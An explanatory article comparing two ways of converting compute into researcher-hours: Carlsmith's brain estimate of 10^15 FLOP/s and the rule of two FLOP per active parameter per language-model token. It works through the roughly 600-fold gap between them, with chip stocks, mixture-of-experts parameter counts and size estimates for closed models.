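# How much computation equals an hour of a researcher's work: brain-based and token-based estimates compared

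## The two calculations and the gap between them

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence often need to convert amounts of computer hardware into equivalent amounts of human labor. If an AI system can do part of a researcher's job, the amount of research a company can get done without hiring anyone depends on how many copies of the system its chips can run at once. To estimate how many hours of a researcher's work a stock of chips could supply per day, forecasters divide the computation the chips can perform in a day by the computation that one hour of research takes.

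Analysts can estimate the top number roughly from chip counts. The bottom number is harder to estimate, and forecasters commonly start from either the human brain's estimated computing power or the amount of text that a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, processes as it works. With ordinary-looking values for every input, the brain-based answer is 600 times larger than the text-based one.

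### Units of computation and text

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format similar to scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a rate, much as kilometers differ from kilometers per hour. People write such large quantities as powers of ten, such as 10^15, which is a one followed by fifteen zeros. Each factor of ten is an "order of magnitude", so a 600-fold gap is a little under three orders of magnitude.

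Besides doing arithmetic, a computer must store information and move it quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units from sitting idle. Carlsmith (2020) points this out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, but sets the problem aside by assuming that memory and communication are adequate. A simple count of FLOP for a language model relies on the same assumption.

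Language models work on tokens, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The visible answer can be a small part of a model's total output, because many models also generate "reasoning tokens" before they answer. OpenAI bills these as output, although they don't appear in the answer.

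A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers set during training. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, but many models use only a fraction of them, called the active parameters, to process any given token. Running a trained model is called inference. Training takes far more computation than any single use of the finished model, but both calculations leave it out. They estimate only the computation needed to do the work with a system that is already capable of it.

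### The two formulas and the reference case

The brain method takes the rate of computation that would be enough to match a human brain and lets it run for an hour, which has 3,600 seconds:

FLOP per hour = 3,600 × brain FLOP/s

The rate on the right is the brain anchor. Its usual value is 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith reached mainly by estimating the computation needed to reproduce the signals between brain cells.

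The token method multiplies the cost of one token by the number of tokens that stand for an hour of work:

FLOP per hour = 2 × active parameters × tokens per hour

The factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026).

Now put numbers in. Let the brain anchor be 10^15 FLOP/s. Let the model have 10^11 active parameters, or 100 billion, which falls inside the range of 50 to 300 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025. And let an hour of work be 30,000 tokens, about the pace at which people think in words. Then:

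Brain method: 3,600 × 10^15 = 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour

Token method: 2 × 10^11 × 30,000 = 6 × 10^15 FLOP per hour

Dividing the first result by the second gives the gap ratio, 600. These inputs make up the reference case. Every input is a multiplier or a divisor, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes the ratio tenfold, and errors in several inputs can compound or cancel.

The gap can also be stated per token. Thirty thousand tokens an hour is a little over 8 tokens a second. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and produces 8 tokens of thought in that time, it uses about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP per token, while the model uses 2 × 10^11. With the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second, the model would produce 5,000 tokens a second. The blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* does this calculation for models that use between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP per token and gets 1,000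 to 10,000 tokens a second. No one thinks in words nearly that fast. Either most of the brain's computation goes into something other than the next word of inner speech, or one of the inputs is badly off, or the two methods measure different things.

Epoch AI made the published comparison closest to the reference case in October 2025. It put OpenAI's computation for inference at about 10^25 FLOP per day and asked how many "digital workers" that could support. Counting tokens at the speed of human thought gave 80 million. Dividing by 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain gave about 100,000, which Epoch AI described as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. That factor fits the 80 million much better than Epoch AI's headline estimate of 7 million, which blends the thinking-speed count with a lower one and is only 70 times the brain-based figure.

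That comparison also assumes different working hours. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, a daily budget of 10^25 FLOP can run about 116,000 brains around the clock, whereas the token-based workers work eight-hour days. This makes the gap three times wider than it would be if both worked the same hours. Comparing them per hour of work, as the two formulas do, avoids the problem.

### From a stock of chips to researcher-hours

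The forecaster's division also needs a numerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million "H100-equivalents" at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip designed for AI work. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak rate of operations on 8-bit numbers with the H100's. The 8-bit format is short and imprecise, but many models tolerate it well.

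NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second in that format, assuming that the chip can skip some of the zeros in its data. Without that shortcut, the rate is half as high, about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. (With 16-bit numbers it halves again, to about 10^15, which is why people sometimes say that one H100 matches one brain.) At 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the whole stock peaks at about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP per day.

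The chips could supply 83 million researcher-hours a day if each hour takes 3.6 × 10^18 operations, as the brain method estimates, or 50 billion if each takes 6 × 10^15, as the token method estimates.

Neither total is realistic as it stands. Chips in use run below their peak speed, partly because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that inference achieves only 5 to 30 percent of peak, a share called the utilization. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI also split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving users. Discounts like these lower both totals in the same proportion if they are applied to both, so the factor of 600 between the totals does not change.

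### Three meanings of a researcher-hour

A researcher-hour is the work a skilled human researcher completes in one hour. To estimate the computation equivalent to it, a forecaster has to decide what to count, and there are at least three options.

The brain-based method estimates how much computation should be enough to match a brain running for an hour, rather than measuring what the researcher's work needs. The estimate is the same whether the researcher solves a hard problem or sits through a dull meeting, and it covers eyesight and balance as well as reasoning. Carlsmith asked what rate of computation would suffice for any cognitive task a human brain can do. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the brain's tasks in general, then 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP is enough for that one,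 provided that somebody has the right software.

The task may well be possible with less computation. Carlsmith compares his problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when there is only one old bridge to study. Counting its bricks shows that 100,000 are enough, but not what the minimum is. And if the old bridge is made of steel, there may be no good answer to how many bricks it is "equivalent" to, which is why he declines to call 10^15 FLOP/s the brain's equivalent.

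One can instead count the words that pass through the researcher's head in an hour, as if they made up the work. The reference case's 30,000 tokens come from such a count, called a thinking-rate estimate. This estimate treats one token of human thought as equivalent to one model token, but Epoch AI doubted that this holds across tasks. It gave the example of translation, where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. The gap ratio of 600 therefore compares an hour of brain activity with an hour of inner speech, and neither measures how much research gets done.

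The remaining candidate is an hour's worth of finished work, which is the researcher-hour in the strict sense. To make this task-matched estimate, the forecaster picks a task that takes a skilled person an hour, gives it to an AI system and counts the tokens the system uses to complete it. For software tasks from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can handle, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour, or roughly 3 to 30 times the thinking-rate figure. Only the last term of the token formula changes. This method can't cover any parts of research that the system can't yet do.

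Another estimate, in *Compute as People* by the blogger caseymilkweed, uses market prices to convert human labor into chip time. AI systems' runs on METR's tasks cost about $6 for each hour of human labor, which caseymilkweed converted into roughly half an hour of rented H100 time. At the chip's peak 8-bit rate, half an hour is 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, almost exactly the brain method's figure. The match means little, because the estimate came from prices and a rented chip performs far fewer operations than its peak rate allows.

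AI companies have begun to report their own research in similar-sounding units. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor, where an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. It matches none of the three meanings, because in eight hours an agent may finish something that would have taken a person a morning or a week. When OpenAI grades the difficulty of tasks, it switches to the time a human would have needed, which is the finished-work meaning. But more than half of the tasks of four to eight human hours that agents completed successfully over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention, so people still did some of the work counted in those hours.

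## The brain estimate of 10^15 operations per second

Estimates of the brain's speed in FLOP/s describe how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. Nobody can measure the brain's own speed in FLOP/s, as they would a chip's, because neurons don't do arithmetic on floating-point numbers. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of making the estimate. He puts most weight on a count of the signals that pass between neurons, and the usual figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is in the middle of the range this count gives.

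### Counting signals between neurons

The brain has about 10^11 neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, along a fiber that branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse pushes the next neuron's voltage up or down, and if the voltage gets high enough, that neuron fires too.

A computer could simulate all the chemistry behind this, at enormous cost. Carlsmith reasons that a model can leave most of it out. Whatever happens inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets the signals right should perform as well as the brain. His "mechanistic method" therefore starts from a count of signals:

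FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

Most estimates of the number of synapses fall between 10^14 and 10^15. The average firing rate is harder to determine. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed averages of 10 to 100. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because of the energy that spikes require. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

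The last input is the arithmetic needed for each spike at each synapse. In the simplest model, a synapse has a fixed strength, and a spike adds that strength to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP to leave room for complications. For example, a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike to track it.

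One case, multiplied through, looks like this:

10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 FLOP = 10^15 FLOP/s

With every input at its lowest value the result is 10^13, and with every input at its highest it is 10^17.

A model of the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. Eugene Izhikevich's simple model takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, takes about 10^17. The brain model must also account for learning, which changes the strength of synapses. In artificial networks, learning by the standard training method roughly doubles the computation. Neurons also communicate through slow-spreading chemicals, and other brain cells may play a part. Carlsmith guesses that these add little to the total, because they are mostly slower, less precise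 or rarer than spikes.

Synapses, firing and learning all fit into the range from 10^13 to 10^17, but Carlsmith didn't estimate them independently, so this is less reassuring than it may look. He started with one FLOP per spike and then noted that a hundred times as much would cover many of the more complicated models. The range reflects a judgment about how much detail is enough, and multiplying the numbers doesn't test that judgment.

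The formula also counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update everything at fixed time steps. With one-millisecond steps, even one FLOP per synapse per step comes to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s.

Simulating the brain in more detail raises the figure much further. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to emulate a brain, which means reproducing its inner workings as well as its performance. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a review by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, lists their estimates for the three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found most plausible. A network of spiking neurons takes 10^18 FLOP/s, a model of the neurons' detailed electrical behavior takes 10^22, and one that includes the cells' metabolism takes 10^25.

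### Scaling up from vision

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scale up the computer's FLOP/s to the whole brain. Carlsmith (2020) calls this the functional method in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his findings.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computation from that of the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, estimated that this takes 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the brain. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output more fully may need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone.

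It is also unclear how to scale up from the retina to the brain, which is between a thousand and a million times as large, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's retina estimate gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, while scaling up the neural network estimates gives 10^16 to 10^20. These results span eight orders of magnitude, so the retina is little help in judging whether 10^15 is right.

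Carlsmith also tries the visual cortex, the region that processes what the eyes send to the brain. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP to assign a picture to one of 1,000 categories. People can recognize about ten images a second, so the classifier needs 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up with them. To scale this up, one has to know what share of the brain does the same job. The visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, but it does much more than put pictures into categories. Suppose that classification takes up 1 percent of its capacity, and so at most 0.1 percent of the brain's. Suppose also that the classifier would need 100 times more computation to be fully as good as a person. Then:

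10^10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s

This matches the usual figure only because of the two suppositions. Carlsmith calls his values for them "very made-up", and other values he tries give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He takes the exercise as weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low.

The engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons using systems that recognize images and speech and translate text. He concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. His conclusion draws on several tasks instead of one, but it also depends on matching narrow AI tasks to parts of the brain.

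### Limits from energy and communication

Erasing one bit of information always costs a minimum amount of energy, a law of physics that goes by the name of Landauer's principle. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most this many bits per second:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21

Ordinary FLOPs erase bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and only if each FLOP erased a single bit. Carlsmith puts the limit at about 10^21 for 8-bit operations, and it is about 10^19 with the multiplication circuits that chips use.

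This limit is not a strict upper bound on the computation needed to match the brain, because the brain may not use operations that resemble FLOPs, and even a complicated calculation can in theory be done with very few erasures. Still, several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that the real requirement is far below the limit, partly because the brain's hardware uses much more energy than the physical minimum.

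Another approach starts from how fast the brain moves information and assumes that a well-designed machine has computing power in proportion to its communication. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain communicates no better than a V100, an older Nvidia chip that performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. If the brain is no better at computing either, 10^14 FLOP/s is enough to match it.

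AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a benchmark for supercomputers called traversed edges per second, or TEPS, which measures how fast a machine can follow the links in a huge random network. If one treats each synapse as a link and each arriving spike as a traversal, the brain's score is the number of synapses times the average firing rate:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 × (0.1 to 2) = (0.18 to 6.4) × 10^14 TEPS

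Eight supercomputers the group looked at had a little over 500 FLOP/s for each TEPS. At that ratio, the brain's score converts to between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, at least a hundred times Christiano's figure.

The weak point of this estimate is the ratio used to convert TEPS to operations per second. The TEPS benchmark exists because supercomputers had become much better at arithmetic than at moving data. The ratio therefore reflects how much arithmetic those machines can do, and a machine capable of far less might do the brain's job just as well. The TEPS estimate also isn't an independent check on the mechanistic method, since both multiply the number of synapses by firing rates.

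### What the estimate claims

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is "more likely than not" enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software, which could be very hard to write. He thinks it less than 10 percent likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These probabilities express his own confidence. He doesn't claim that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, or that a machine must perform that many to match it.

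In Carlsmith's bridge analogy, the number of bricks in the old bridge is enough to build another, but it isn't the minimum, and a steel bridge has no equivalent in bricks until someone specifies what the two bridges must have in common. Carlsmith lists several possible requirements for a machine compared with the brain. It might only have to do the same tasks, or do them in a brain-like way, or be something that engineers could find and build.

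A forecaster estimating the computation needed for an hour of research should look for a figure close to the amount used by the most efficient available system that can do the work. Suppose that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, but that a better program could do the same research with 10^12. Carlsmith's claim would still be true, but a forecaster who used 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour would overestimate the computation needed by a factor of a thousand. The estimate could also be too low. If nobody has yet found the software that makes 10^15 FLOP/s enough, existing systems may need more, or may be unable to do the work at any speed.

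The estimate that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough for brain-like competence is easily mistaken for an estimate of how much is needed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) first asks how many FLOP/s would be sufficient for a mind like ours, then presents Carlsmith's 10^15 as the amount "needed" for brain-like competence. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats 10^15 FLOP/s as equivalent to what the brain does and multiplies it by the seconds in a year to get about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. It then raises this about thirtyfold, to 10^24, because the brain is highly efficient, and uses the result as the minimum yearly compute for running AI on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

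There is a reasonable case for adjusting the figure upward, because artificial systems may get less out of each operation than the brain does. Ajeya Cotra drew on her colleague Carlsmith's work in a 2020 forecast of when developers could afford to train AI that transforms the economy. She allowed for this difference by setting her central estimate for running such a system at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times his figure. The adjustment is a guess about the quality of human-made software, and researchers can now test it on working systems. The brain's low energy use is not a good reason for the adjustment, because the energy the brain uses per operation has no bearing on how many operations a computer needs.

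### Reasons to think less is enough

The mechanistic method can also give estimates below 10^15. AI Impacts' count of about 2 × 10^14 synapses is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. If Lennie's firing rate of 0.16 per second holds for the whole brain, about 3 × 10^13 spikes reach synapses every second. At one FLOP each, these spikes take about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so a budget of 10^14 FLOP/s allows for some complications.

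Counting every signal may be unnecessary. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same thing. Carlsmith cites work by Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar (2017) suggesting that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. A program that tracked those variables directly could skip simulating most of the neurons. Carlsmith writes that he would look into this first if he had more time.

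He also applies his method to a machine whose speed is known. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, which switch up to about 10^9 times a second. An engineer who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Someone who understands the chip can do the same arithmetic directly, without simulating the transistors. If synapses implement thought the way transistors implement arithmetic, 10^15 could also be far too high.

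The brain also evolved under constraints that engineers don't share. It had to be made of slow, noisy cells, fit inside a skull, run on 20 watts and grow from a short genetic code, and evolution could never start over with a new design. Some of the brain's complexity may exist only to cope with these limits.

A single neuron takes in and sends out little information, but this is weaker evidence that a simple calculation could turn its inputs into its outputs. Carlsmith points out that a task with small inputs and outputs can still require a great deal of computation. Factoring one number of about 800 bits, for example, took around 900 years of processor time. For the same reason, the few words that come out of a thought may be a poor guide to the computation behind it.

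All of these arguments describe savings that depend on knowing how the brain does its job, which nobody has worked out. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, and failed to recover how it processes information, even though they could observe and change every part of it. The V100 example shows that counting components can greatly overestimate computation, but it doesn't show that this happens with brains.

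Real hardware would also lose some of the savings assumed in the low estimates. Those estimates count no operations for synapses that receive no spike, which is most synapses at any given moment. Chips built for AI often still do the multiplication when an input is zero, as it would be for these synapses.

Memory is a further problem. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain's storage at about 10^15 bytes, which is only an order-of-magnitude guess. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing that much would take about 12,500 of them, even if one chip could handle the arithmetic. Many copies of one model could share the same stored numbers. Still, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues also find, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), that the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains are memory capacity and the connections between chips, not processing power.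 They consider the shortage of data about real brains a more fundamental limit than hardware.

### Reasons to think more is required

The highest estimate that rests on an experiment comes from a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith discusses. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. Accurate prediction required a network seven layers deep. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the simulation, a single hidden layer was enough, so the extra layers were needed to model that receptor's effect.

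Carlsmith calculates that the large network performs about 10^7 multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons needs such a network, the total for one brain is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is more than half the combined peak speed of all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

There are good reasons to doubt that matching a brain takes this much computation. Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller network could probably predict the neuron. They also required very exact predictions of both voltage and spike timing, and the brain may not depend on such precision in either. Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, the neuron may not be able to do everything the network can, just as a hurricane can't do the work of a supercomputer that predicts it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living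 neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for a higher figure.

AI systems already complete some software tasks that take a person an hour, using a tiny fraction of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The computation needed to imitate every neuron therefore can't be the minimum for those tasks.

Learning is a more plausible source of uncounted computation. Neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, and some models give each synapse several interacting variables instead of a single strength. Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the gates in a cell's membrane, which far outnumber its synapses. A model that had to track those channels would need many more operations per second.

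Recent work hasn't settled the estimate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives figures between about 9 × 10^16 and 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The lower ones come from multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP and by 1,000 to 2,000 updates per second, the fastest rate at which a neuron could fire. The same calculation with Carlsmith's average firing rates gives about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about how often a computer must update each neuron, not because of any new measurement of the brain.

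*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16 FLOP/s as its reference unit and reports that estimates in the literature range from 10^15 to 10^17. The 10^16 figure is a convention chosen from older estimates, so it adds no evidence for a figure above 10^15.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that since 2008, researchers have become able to record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex and have mapped the complete wiring of several fruit fly brains. But researchers still don't know which biological details a faithful model needs. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring has been known since 1986, models reproduce only specific behaviors. The obstacle is that scientists don't know what each cell does, since computing power can hardly be the limit with so few neurons.

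Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive than those for a higher one, and this seems right for research work. Evidence that neurons are complicated doesn't show that a computer must copy that complexity, but a single program that does the same job with less computation is enough to lower the estimate of the minimum needed.

### What an hour of brain time includes

The brain estimate includes everything the brain does in an hour, even controlling breathing and listening for the phone. One could instead try to count only the part of the brain that does the research.

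The cerebellum, a region at the back of the head that helps to control movement, seems the easiest part of the brain to leave out of the estimate. A very small number of people have no cerebellum, and according to some reports, some of them have only mildly affected intelligence, though others have severe difficulties. The cerebellum contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons, but leaving it out lowers the estimate by much less than 80 percent. The mechanistic method mostly counts synapses, and the cerebellum may have only a small share of them. It also has only about 10 percent of the brain's mass and uses less than 10 percent of its energy.

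Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of the brain to stop severe seizures. In one study that Carlsmith cites, the IQ scores of 34 of 53 such patients changed by less than 15 points. A stable score could still be too low for research, however.

Carlsmith does not reduce his figure for this reason, because he wants a budget that covers everything the brain can do, including neurosurgery and calligraphy. He also doubts that leaving parts out could lower the figure by a factor of ten. An hour of research involves fewer kinds of task, so some reduction is fair, but nobody has measured how much. Even the visual cortex is hard to exclude, since researchers need sight to read graphs and the region has functions besides vision. If half of the brain's computation serves research, the hourly figure falls from 3.6 × 10^18 to 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Reducing it to a tenth would mean assuming that research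 thought uses only a small part of the brain.

The brain keeps changing its synapses while it works, and the estimate of 10^15 operations per second is meant to include the computation this takes. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while it is in use, and the token method leaves out training. If learning doubles the computation a brain needs, as it roughly does for artificial networks, excluding learning from the brain estimate as well would halve it.

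Counting the hours a researcher doesn't work raises the estimate. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in 24 hours. Dividing that total by eight working hours gives 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP per hour, three times the usual figure. Whether the other 16 hours should count depends on what the brain does in them. If sleep fixes the day's lessons in memory, a machine that works like a brain may have to do something similar. If the brain is only resting or attending to things other than work, a computer can skip those hours, as the formula with 3,600 seconds assumes.

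This choice can be hard to see in a yearly budget. *GATE*'s figure of 10^24 FLOP per year is based on a brain that computes every second of the year. Spread over 2,000 working hours, that figure is 5 × 10^20 FLOP per hour, about 140 times the usual one. Most of the difference comes from the thirtyfold increase for efficiency, and the rest from counting nights, weekends and holidays.

The choice of hours and brain parts matters much less than the choice of how much detail a model of the brain needs:

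| Assumption | Brain FLOP/s | FLOP per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest count of signals, one FLOP each | 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^16 |
| One FLOP per signal, with some margin | 10^14 | 3.6 × 10^17 |
| Usual anchor, half of the brain counted | 5 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^18 |
| Usual anchor | 10^15 | 3.6 × 10^18 |
| Usual anchor, 24 hours charged to 8 hours of work | 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| Tenfold allowance for less efficient software | 10^16 | 3.6 × 10^19 |
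| Highest count of signals, 100 FLOP each | 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 7.2 × 10^24 |

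## The computation a language model spends on each token

Engineers can list every operation a language model performs, so they don't need to estimate its computation from indirect evidence, as researchers do for the brain. When the text is short, the computation per token depends almost entirely on how many parameters the model uses to process each token.

### Two operations per active parameter

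A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication. The layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the products to get a new list. A tiny layer that turns three numbers into two would compute:

y₁ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

y₂ = w₄x₁ + w₅x₂ + w₆x₃

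This takes six multiplications, one for each weight. If each sum starts from zero, it also takes six additions. However large the layer is, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights, so:

FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters

The same rule applies to tokens the model reads and tokens it writes. It leaves out some small operations, such as rescaling the numbers between layers, and part of the attention mechanism, which can require a lot of computation when the text is long.

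### Active and total parameters

A "dense" model uses every weight to process every token. Most large models released in 2026 instead use a mixture-of-experts design. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. The model doesn't use the other experts for that token.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts to choose from and uses 16 of them per token, plus two that always run. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active ones. The two counts give very different costs per token:

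With active parameters: 2 × 1.04 × 10^11 ≈ 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP

With total parameters: 2 × 2.8 × 10^12 = 5.6 × 10^12 FLOP

The second figure is 27 times too high. At 30,000 tokens per hour, using it would reduce the ratio between the brain-based and token-based estimates from about 580 to about 21, and an analyst might conclude that the two methods nearly agree.

Other developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also publish both counts. The figures below come from Moonshot AI's model card, its earlier report *Kimi K2* (2025), and two reports by DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

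| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 6.4 × 10^10 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 2.6 × 10^10 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.8 × 10^10 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, writing | 552 billion | 16 billion | 3.2 × 10^10 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reading | 552 billion | 8 billion | 1.6 × 10^10 | 69 |
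| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.1 × 10^11 | 27 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has two rows because it skips much of the computation in the upper half of its layers for most of the tokens it reads. The total shown excludes another 196 billion parameters, which are in a memory that the model accesses only sparsely. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026, is K3 with further training, according to Kimi's announcement, and has the same number of parameters.

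The reference case assumes 100 billion active parameters. That is about right for Kimi K3, but twice the number for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and six times the number V4.1-Flash uses when generating text.

### Estimates for closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their leading models. Outsiders usually estimate them from a model's price and speed, after guessing the developer's profit margin and how efficiently it uses its chips. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, 50 to 300 billion active parameters, spans a factor of six and gives between 10^11 and 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

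Training computation offers another clue. In training, each token takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter, because the developer's software must also work out how to adjust the weights. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. This doesn't reveal a model's size unless one also knows how much text the developer used. Suppose it was 60 tokens for each active parameter. The largest model that fits the budget then has N active parameters, where:

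6 × N × 60N = 10^26, so N ≈ 5.3 × 10^11

At 120 tokens per parameter, the limit drops to about 370 billion.

In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov used the disclosure to revise his guess for the Claude Opus 4 models from about 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion. His old guess, with 120 training tokens per parameter, implied 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training, well over the disclosed figure. The new one, with 60 tokens per parameter, implies about 7 × 10^25. He also had to assume that Anthropic uses its chips less efficiently than he had thought, to keep the model's price consistent with its size. The result is still a guess because so many inputs are adjustable, but it suggests that some closed models use several times the reference case's 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A model with 450 billion active parameters would use 9 × 10^11.

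Li estimated the sizes of closed models from their factual knowledge, to avoid guessing about prices and chips. A network can store only a limited number of facts per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts must have more parameters. Li tested 89 open-weight models of known size on 1,400 factual questions, fitted a line relating score to size, and applied it to the closed models' scores. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters.

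In the blog post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers tried to reproduce that number. They found that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. They also found that Li's code, contrary to the paper, rounded negative scores up to zero, which raised the small models' scores and distorted the line. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They don't trust that figure either, and Li agreed in reply that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

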